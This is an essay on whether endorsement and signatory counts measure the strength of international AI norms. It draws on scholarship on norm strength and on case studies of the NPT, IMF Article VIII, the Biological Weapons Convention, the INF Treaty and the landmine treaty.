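# Signatory counts as a measure of the strength of international AI norms

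## What an endorsement count measures and what norm strength means

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Governments have tried to build such norms for artificial intelligence through summit declarations, pledges on military use, resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly and a Council of Europe treaty. Officials, journalists and campaigners tend to judge each text by its endorsement count, the number of states that signed, endorsed, ratified or voted for it. The count is easy to find and compare, but it is much less clear whether it tracks what governments do afterwards in their laws, military rules and purchases.

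Two votes on AI in the military domain illustrate that an endorsement count can rise without showing whether the norm has grown stronger or weaker. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with the United States in favour, according to the state-by-state record in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). Late in 2025 its successor passed by 167 to 5, with the United States voting no alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The yes votes rose by eight even though the state with the world's largest military budget had switched to no. Higher attendance explains part of the rise, as the number of states casting no vote at all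 fell from 27 to 16, and at least eleven of the new yes votes came from governments that had not voted the year before.

### Four acts, one number

Endorsement commits a government to less than any of the other acts that people count. The government states its political support for a non-binding text, so breaking the pledge has no legal consequence, and a later government can drop it without notice. Most of the AI texts are of this kind: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on AI safety, the documents of the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) and the US Political Declaration on military AI.

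A vote for a General Assembly resolution shows support for one text on one day. Outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, these resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The 2024 resolution on military AI, according to a UN summary, encouraged states to "pursue efforts at all levels". Vote totals also depend on turnout. The military AI resolution won 165 votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member has a seat, and later 159 in the full Assembly, although no additional state voted against it.

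Signature is a treaty term. By signing, a state formally indicates that it intends to join a treaty. Signing usually does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but the law of treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the later act by which the state consents to be legally bound by those terms. It often requires a vote in parliament and sometimes new domestic legislation. A state that never signed can join in one step, called accession. Even then, the treaty binds no state until it enters into force, which often happens only after a set number of ratifications.

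The number of states taking each of these acts can differ widely. The United Nations reported that 119 states voted in 2025 for a resolution urging all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By October of that year, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 were parties to it. Any of these figures could be cited as the level of world support for a nuclear ban, but none of them shows that no nuclear-armed state has signed.

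There are fewer measures to choose from for AI norms, because governments have so few AI agreements to ratify. The US National Intelligence Council (2022) observed that many norms since the 1990s drew on frameworks that did not always require lengthy formal steps such as ratification, and that many norms on emerging technology were still at an early stage of negotiation. Apart from the total for the Council of Europe convention, the AI totals in circulation mostly count endorsements and votes, the two acts that require the least of a government.

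### Why people count

Campaigners cite vote counts because numbers spread easily. In November 2024 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the result under the title *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 161 states had approved a new round of talks in New York. When the full Assembly confirmed the resolution, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) used the vote to press for treaty negotiations. It also named the states outside the majority, including Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, and noted that many of them invest heavily in military AI. This information about the states outside the majority matters at least as much as the total, but headlines usually omit it.

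There are also better reasons to count signatories. Each state has one vote, so a large majority gives a text legitimacy that a pact among great powers lacks. Breadth also matters to lawyers. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) notes that international law rarely develops without widespread state consent. Political science also appears to offer a threshold for how many endorsements are enough.

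The threshold comes from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes three stages in the life of a successful norm. First, committed advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt the norm. When enough governments have done so, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads fast, in what is called a cascade. States now adopt it even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want legitimacy, want to conform, and have leaders who want to be well regarded. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that those that do have rarely reached it before about a third of all states had adopted the norm.

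Their main evidence is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Their second case is landmines. About 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and by December the figure was 124. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these 124 states ratified the landmine treaty that month, but the treaty only opened for signature in December 1997, so these must be signatures, a small slip that shows how easily even careful work can confuse signing with ratifying.

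People who borrow the one-third figure tend to overlook that it counted states which changed their own electoral laws to extend suffrage. A government that votes for a resolution has done nothing comparable. A third of the UN's 193 members is 65, and the military AI resolution received 159 votes in its first year. If those votes were adoptions in the suffrage sense, the norm would have passed its tipping point that year, and a supporter as large as the United States would have found it awkward to withdraw its support twelve months later.

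Finnemore and Sikkink were also more cautious about the one-third threshold than those who borrowed it. They called it a tentative hypothesis and acknowledged that no theory yet explained why norms tip. In a footnote, they suggested that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force could stand in for the critical mass. The landmine treaty, their own example, needed 40, well under a third of states, so their two measures give different thresholds for it.

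Finnemore and Sikkink's more important qualification is that states differ in normative weight, and that some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A state that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to a ban on them. France and Britain both produced mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think the two governments' decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as with South Africa under Nelson Mandela. They do not require every critical state to adopt the norm, since the landmine norm spread although the United States refused the treaty. For an AI text, sixty endorsers that include the main developers and military users of the technology may therefore matter more than 160 that do not, and the total alone does not distinguish the two cases.

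### How scholars define norm strength

Researchers who measure norms mostly do not rely on a count of endorsements, but they disagree about what to use instead. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that assessments vary widely depending on the concepts used and have often led to competing conclusions.

In an influential paper, *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021) define norm strength as "the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea". They assess it by concordance, the level of international agreement with the idea, and institutionalization, the degree to which international rules and organizations incorporate it. They applied these measures to two norms about how societies deal with past atrocities, and found that legal accountability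 became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while truth-seeking emerged later and remains weak.

The measure of concordance that Stimmer discusses uses almost no evidence from states, so an endorsement count does not measure it. It is based on how often and in what terms the reports of international organizations and non-governmental groups refer to the norm, and on how these organizations respond to violations. Stimmer objects that the expectations and reactions of states matter too, and perhaps more. Even on that view, the evidence is what governments say when a real case comes up, which a list of endorsers does not contain.

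Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann (2019) use a broader concept, robustness, which covers both whether actors accept a norm in argument and whether the norm guides behaviour. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, list Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's four indicators of robustness: concordance (acceptance in treaties and public discussion), third-party reactions to violations, compliance (conduct that matches the norm), and implementation (the norm's place in domestic institutions, law and policy).

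The two schemes differ on whether a norm's strength depends on how states behave. Finnemore and Sikkink had already separated a norm's strength from changes in behaviour, for the good reason that if compliance is part of the definition of a strong norm, researchers can no longer ask whether strong norms produce compliance. In their later chapter, *Rethinking Norm Change* (2024), Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon likewise criticise the field for relying too much on behavioural measures. By contrast, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013) that neither words nor deeds are enough on their own. If a government tortures prisoners and other states condemn it, the ban on torture may end up stronger. But if violations become common and nobody calls them violations any more, the ban is eroding, however many states have signed the treaty.

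Assessing a norm's strength requires evidence of both how widely governments accept it and how far it shapes conduct, including when obeying it is against a government's interests. An endorsement count can provide evidence only of acceptance.

The 2013 paper also separates two kinds of dispute. Governments may argue about how a norm applies to a case, which is normal and often clarifies the norm, or they may deny that the norm should bind anyone, which tends to weaken it over time. The American no vote of 2025 is closer to the second kind. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation objected to starting towards a global governance regime with centralized control over AI. A vote total counts that objection the same as a minor disagreement over drafting.

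Simmons and Jo (2019) point out in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that treaties do not necessarily signal deep acceptance, and that resolutions can be compromises that governments support for different reasons. They also quote the scholar Richard Price's conclusion that no quantitative rule can settle how much practice, among how many states, makes a norm. They recommend looking at beliefs, rhetoric and actions together, and including international organizations, courts, publics and armed groups as well as states. Studying the norms against war crimes and other atrocities, they found that about 60 of some 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made humanitarian commitments of their own, which a count of governments would miss.

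Simmons and Jo consider the variety of a norm's supporters as important as their number, because supporters that differ in region, interests and power are unlikely to all abandon the norm in response to the same shock. In 2014, 58 states sponsored a Security Council draft that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court, and nearly 70 percent of them were European. Simmons and Jo took both the low number of sponsors and their similarity as a hint that the norm was weak.

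The table sets these indicators against what a count can show.

| Indicator | Evidence that would show it | What an endorsement count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Treaties, official statements, reports by international bodies | Part of it: formal acceptance by governments at one moment |
| Institutionalization | Binding rules, courts, inspectorates, standing committees | Something, if the count is of ratifications of a treaty in force |
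| Third-party reactions | Protests, sanctions or loss of standing after a violation | Nothing |
| Compliance | Conduct that matches the text | Nothing |
| Implementation | Domestic law, military doctrine, agency rules | Nothing directly, though ratification may require new law |
| Support beyond states | Positions and conduct of companies, publics, armed groups | Nothing |

Even the first row needs care, because acceptance is a matter of degree. In a study of international organizations, Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) found that decision-making bodies usually recognize a principle before they fully adopt it, and that some never move past recognition, possibly because they recognize it only for show. Governments can presumably also stop at recognition, and a list of endorsers doesn't show which ones have.

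### Five questions for each case

The gaps in the right-hand column suggest what to ask of any AI text that arrives with a number attached.

1. Whom does the count include, and who is missing? The states to look for first are those that build the technology, buy it or use it in war. After that comes variety, since a long list from one region or alliance may break up all at once. Absent states need interpreting. Stimmer reads a government's silence as indecision while rival interpretations are still in play, and as tacit approval once one of them is about to prevail.

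2. What does the text require beyond existing practice? Scholars call this depth, and a shallow text can attract everyone because it changes nothing for anyone. Stimmer's distinction between a frame (the principle) and a claim (the action that follows from it) helps here. "Torture is prohibited" is a frame, and "this state must stop waterboarding" is a claim. Governments can agree on a frame such as responsible use while disagreeing about every weapon to which it might apply.

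3. Did doctrine or law change afterwards? Doctrine means the official rules and guidance by which armed forces plan and fight. A new rule that repeats the text's wording is good evidence of implementation. A rule that predates the text suggests a selection effect, in which states that already behaved this way are the ones that joined.

4. Did procurement change? Governments reveal priorities in what they buy and in the conditions they write into contracts. There is a particular reason to watch this for weapons. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on autonomous weapons, who argue that norms can also grow out of development, testing and deployment, with no public debate, and can contradict principles that states profess. On that account a list of endorsers could lengthen while engineers and commanders settle the working norm somewhere else.

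5. Does anyone monitor conduct, and do violations draw a reaction? Reactions can show strength even when a government is dodging blame. After the chemical attack in Syria in 2017, Stimmer notes, Russia disputed the facts and condemned the American missile strikes that followed, but it did not deny the ban on chemical weapons. For military AI the obstacle comes earlier, because outsiders can seldom see what part software played in an attack, and governments cannot protest a violation that they cannot identify.

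## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: do members behave differently because they joined?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a good case for testing these questions, because almost every state has joined it and very few have broken it. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for now, but they promise to work towards disarmament and to help the other members with peaceful nuclear technology. Those other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Many of these governments disliked the arrangement at the time. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

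Nearly all states have joined the treaty. Info Nexus' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* puts the total at 191 parties in 2024. That figure usually includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the other parties have never settled its status. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined, and the first three have nuclear weapons.

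Members' record of conduct also looks good. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted one withdrawal in fifty years and found that no country had built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq, Libya and North Korea did run secret weapons programmes as members. Even with a few disputed cases added, that is a low rate for a treaty with about 190 members.

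Few members have violated the NPT, but most never wanted nuclear weapons or could not have built them. Costa Rica, which has no army, would have gone without nuclear weapons even if the treaty did not exist. Sweden did plan a bomb, but it had largely dropped the plan by the time it signed in 1968. The low rate of violation is therefore what one would expect whether the treaty restrained its members or they were going to comply anyway.

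### A hundred imaginary states

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading, because members may comply far more often even if the treaty changes no state's behavior. Suppose 60 of 100 states would comply with a treaty's rules whether or not it existed. Fifty of those 60 join. Ten of the other 40 also join, perhaps because membership looks respectable, but keep breaking the rules. Members then comply at a rate of 83 percent and non-members at 25 percent, a gap of 58 percentage points.

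Now suppose that two of the 10 insincere members change their conduct because they joined.

| Case | Members who comply | Non-members who comply | All states that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty changes nothing | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 60 of 100 |
| Two members change their conduct | 52 of 60 (87%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 62 of 100 |
| The treaty changes nothing, but ten more compliant states join | 60 of 70 (86%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 60 of 100 |

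In the middle row, the treaty has a real effect, but it changes the members' rate by only about three points. That may still matter a great deal if the two states were about to build nuclear weapons. Someone who credited the whole gap to the treaty would put the effect at 62 points. The bottom row is relevant when a government announces new signatories, because membership has grown by ten and the gap between members and non-members has widened to 86 points, with no change in what any state does.

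If researchers could see which states would have complied anyway, they could solve this problem by setting those states aside and looking only at the other 40. In the middle row, 2 of the 10 members in that group comply and none of the 30 non-members do, so joining raises compliance by 20 percentage points among the states a treaty can affect. But nobody can observe what a government would have done under different circumstances. Researchers have to infer it, and most of the disagreement described below is about how to do that.

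### Easy promises

The example doesn't account for how demanding the rules are. By the early 1990s several scholars of international regulation had concluded that states generally comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administrations and events outside a government's control, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusions these scholars drew from it.

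"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" describes a school board member who favours cutting the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

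Downs and colleagues propose judging how demanding a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty's terms with the situation when it was signed, or with the trend before then. They admit that both comparisons are crude.

They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A deeper mutual cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side expects two rounds of retaliation for cheating. The deepest sustainable cut in the model is about 37 percent, and it holds only if cheating would bring permanent retaliation. So when a treaty has no enforcement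 and nobody cheats, a likely explanation is that it requires very little of its members.

Downs and colleagues draw much of their evidence from arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number that existed or was under construction and allowed submarine-launched missiles to increase. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. Neither government had to give up much that it had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues treat as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written, was violated the most. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than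 announced. Ranking these agreements by compliance alone would put the naval treaty last, though it required the most of its members.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge a weak spot in the argument. The strategic arms reduction agreement (START) cut warheads by about 40 percent without any provision for enforcement, so it looks like a deep treaty that worked. They reply that the cuts are being compared with the plans of a Soviet Union that was ceasing to exist, so the true depth may have been smaller. That may well be right, but it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty, and a sceptic can usually find a reason why a successful treaty was shallower than it seemed.

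A single figure for the NPT's depth makes little sense, because the treaty's demands varied so much between members. It required practically nothing of Costa Rica but a great deal of a state with reactors, engineers and a hostile neighbour, and it set no date for the five nuclear powers to disarm. A count of 191 parties treats all these commitments as equal.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have argued most carefully about selection in the case of a monetary rule, where the evidence is far better than for weapons. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty obliges a country to keep its current account free of restrictions, which means the authorities must make foreign currency available to an importer who has a foreign bill to pay. Countries accept the obligation voluntarily but cannot later withdraw. The Fund publishes each country's restrictions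 every year, and countries accepted the rule at very different times, so researchers can compare the same government's restrictions before and after it accepted.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) used these records for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Jana von Stein later tabulated the same data and found that countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for the rest. This raw difference proves as little as the one among the imaginary 100 states, so Simmons controlled for growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments, reserves and IMF loans. The estimated probability of restrictions was 0.87 for a country that had not accepted the rule and 0.69 for an otherwise identical country that had, a gap of 18 points. The effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its last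 restrictions and had all but vanished by the sixth year. Simmons attributed the effect to reputation, because a government that restricts payments loses more credibility with investors if it has legally promised not to.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and noticed when behaviour changed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. In those last four years they already behaved like signatories. This fits how the Fund works, since it generally urges countries to accept the rule only after they have reduced or removed their restrictions. Suppose a new finance minister comes to believe in open markets, lifts the controls and signs four years later. A comparison of signatories with non-signatories would credit the signature with what the minister's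 change of mind had done.

Von Stein adapted a method from the economist James Heckman to try to detect influences that no data set records, such as a minister's convictions. The method jointly estimates which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which non-signatories do, then compares what the measured variables leave unexplained in each. If countries that were unexpectedly keen to sign also restricted less than expected, something unmeasured probably drove both. Among signatories, the correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strong evidence of such a hidden cause. After accounting for it, von Stein found that the legal commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had practically no effect after that.

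In Von Stein's account, the treaty was still useful. Joining took enough effort to deter governments that did not intend to comply, so membership gave investors evidence of a country's intentions. This screening works only when joining takes effort. A government can endorse a summit declaration by sending a minister, which takes almost no effort, so the list of endorsers carries less information.

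Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection was a real problem, but that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to cheat in a bad year, and its promise may then hold it back. They also thought that reforms made shortly before signing might count as an effect of the treaty, if governments made them in order to sign.

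Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a marker for every year after signing, which always predicts perfectly that a country has signed. As a result, the method has no correct estimates to find, even with unlimited data. When they removed the correction for hidden causes and kept the rest of von Stein's model, the estimated effect for countries that had just had restrictions rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure therefore came from other choices, especially how the model accounted for time since the last restriction.

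Simmons and Hopkins instead used matching, pairing each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same on everything measured. For 66 signatories, observed from four years before signing to one year after, they searched 1,634 six-year periods in other countries' histories for partners with the same record of restrictions. They also matched on membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, as stand-ins for the political will that von Stein had called unobservable. They found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. This supports Simmons's view that the treaty had an effect, but the interval is so wide that the effect could be very small or very large.

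Matching cannot pair countries on a trait that nobody has measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, illustrate this with an example from American elections. Two researchers used matching to compare two groups of voters whom nobody had called, one on a list for telephone calls and the other not. The method found a 5.6-point difference in turnout, even though neither group had received a call that could affect it. Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the Article VIII data with a model that allows for hidden causes and makes fewer assumptions about their form. They found that both sides had been partly right. The treaty screened its members, and it also constrained them, by less than Simmons had first estimated but for much longer.

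This is probably the best available answer for Article VIII, and it took eighteen years and thousands of observations to reach. The specific estimate doesn't transfer to other treaties, but it suggests that a treaty's effect is likely to be greater than zero and much smaller than the raw gap between members and non-members.

### Testing the treaty itself

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best-known attempt to test whether ratifying the NPT makes a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Because the states that ratify may differ from those that don't, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared states with a similar inclination to commit themselves, drawing on Lupu's earlier work on inferring governments' preferences from the treaties they join. Ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing the weapons, and they concluded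 that the treaty had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Joining the treaty might change how a state behaves because the treaty's institutions give governments information about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier. Domestic politics can also help hold a government to its commitment once it has joined.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation, whose findings varied. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* makes the sceptical case, asking whether the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the existing record could separate it from other causes.

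The worry is well founded, because perhaps twenty states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, several of them before the treaty existed, and reclassifying two or three can shift a result. The comparison group has also shrunk to almost nothing, and three of the four states still outside the treaty are there because they wanted the bomb. South Africa's late entry is not a clean natural experiment, since it dismantled its small arsenal before joining in 1991, the same pattern as with Article VIII. That could be selection, or, on Simmons and Hopkins's reasoning, South Africa may have disarmed partly so that it could join.

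South Korea raises a different problem. It ratified in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme. That pressure can explain both the ratification and the restraint that followed, and a government's general willingness to join treaties would not reveal it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction still makes their finding more credible than a simple comparison of members with non-members. A modest restraining effect seems more likely than none, but any estimate of its size would be unreliable.

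### When inspectors look harder

The record of violations depends on who was looking, but all of these studies take it as given. Christopher Fariss raised this problem for human rights in a 2014 article, *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*. Researchers score governments on torture and political killing using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The average scores had barely improved in decades, and governments that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture scored somewhat worse than those that had not.

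Fariss argued that monitors had come to use more sources, look in more places and count more kinds of treatment as abuse, so the same conduct would get a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. Fariss's model lets the standard behind these scores shift from year to year, and anchors the scores to records of specific events such as mass killings, which historians can revise later. With that adjustment, respect for rights had improved over time, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better conduct. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov have objected that the improvement comes from the mass-killing records, not from any change in the monitors' standards.

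The same thing can happen under the NPT. Until the early 1990s the IAEA mostly checked the material that governments declared. After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden programme, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that grants them. South Korea brought its version into force in 2004 and disclosed that year that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Under the old rules that experiment might never have become known. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only at particular sites, so the agency made no comparable search of their programmes.

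The imaginary treaty shows how far this can distort a comparison over time. Suppose that in its early years 10 of the 60 members break the rules and inspectors catch four of them. The published compliance rate is 93 percent. Later, two of the ten start complying because of the treaty, and better inspection catches the other eight. The published rate falls to 87 percent, although more members now comply.

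## Biological weapons, intermediate-range missiles and landmines: large counts and small ones

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency can at least visit the nuclear sites that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare. Members of the BWC, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that the convention does not itself ban the use of these weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited, and that it allows work on defences against them.

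Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts the number of parties at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 for December 2025. The reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists eight states outside it: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria.

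A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Council has never investigated a complaint, and any of its five permanent members can veto an inquiry. In 2022 Russia proposed an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold the official text and receive other states' ratifications, but it also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The army already had laboratories for this work. Soon after signing the convention, the leadership added Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories. These produced real vaccines and medicines, which gave them a civilian reason to have fermenters, high-containment laboratories and many microbiologists. Their scientists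 also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and their engineers built plants that could start making weapons if war threatened. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the plant, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. The secret began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families in the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind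 of the plant.

Throughout these years the convention's membership grew and nobody proved a violation, so it looked successful by both measures. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after his own defection that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so joint membership had evidently not convinced them that the Americans were complying. The secrecy may still be evidence that the norm had some force, since a government that expected no outrage over germ weapons would have had less reason to disguise its factories as drug plants.

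From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. A new working group has been trying to strengthen the convention and reports to a review conference in 2027. By July 2026 it had spent 50 working days on substantive discussions (CBW Events, 2026), and its last scheduled session opens on 7 December.

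### Two parties and 2,692 missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had two parties when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems.

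Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers. They then watched crews burn, explode or cut up the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. Each side could also demand short-notice visits, at first 20 a year, and its inspectors had to reach any listed site within nine hours of naming it. Each also kept a permanent team at the gates of one plant in the other's country to check what came out. The American team was at Votkinsk in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20, the mobile Soviet missile that had most alarmed Western Europe, and was still assembling intercontinental missiles. The Soviet team was at Magna in Utah. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency, records that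 the last of 654 SS-20s was destroyed in May 1991.

By any reasonable measure, the INF Treaty was far deeper than the BWC was for most of the BWC's members. Gorbachev's wish for better relations certainly helped, and a sceptic could say, as Downs and colleagues said of START, that the Soviet Union was retreating anyway. But the missiles were in service, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States did, and a later leader could not have quietly reversed the decision while inspections continued.

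Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet territory that the treaty covered, signed an amendment and became parties in 1994, as The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes. The membership more than doubled almost three years after the last missile had been eliminated.

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). In July 2014 the United States reported that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and it repeated the finding every year until 2018. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons. Each government relied on its own intelligence, because no neutral party or inspection team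 could settle the dispute.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. It blamed Russia for violating the treaty, but it also objected that China had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. Two parties were enough in 1987, when they owned almost all the relevant missiles, but by 2019 China's absence was a critical gap.

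### Landmines and the states outside the treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, moved the negotiations out of the UN talks, where any government could block a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, two fewer than Finnemore and Sikkink's figure. It took effect in March 1999. Since then 94 members have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

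Behaviour also changed outside the treaty. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Twelve states remain on the campaign's list of producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The United States has not laid antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), even the major holdouts have largely avoided the weapon for years.

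It is less clear how much of this the treaty caused. The American moratorium on exporting mines dates from October 1992, the same month that six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, so neither the treaty nor the campaign can explain how it began. They may help explain why it lasted. American policy on production has since changed with the presidency. The campaign took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after the Trump administration loosened the rules, and removed it again in 2022 when the Biden administration promised not to make or transfer mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In November 2024, with Ukraine losing ground, the same administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines there. So the norm shaped the policy of a great power outside the treaty, but not strongly enough to prevent that decision.

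Votes on the annual General Assembly resolution on the treaty provide some evidence in favour of counting votes. Thirteen states, among them Finland, Estonia, Nigeria and Türkiye, joined the treaty after repeatedly voting for the resolution, so a yes vote can be an early sign of commitment. But Singapore also votes yes, while defending its right to acquire mines and remaining on the list of producers.

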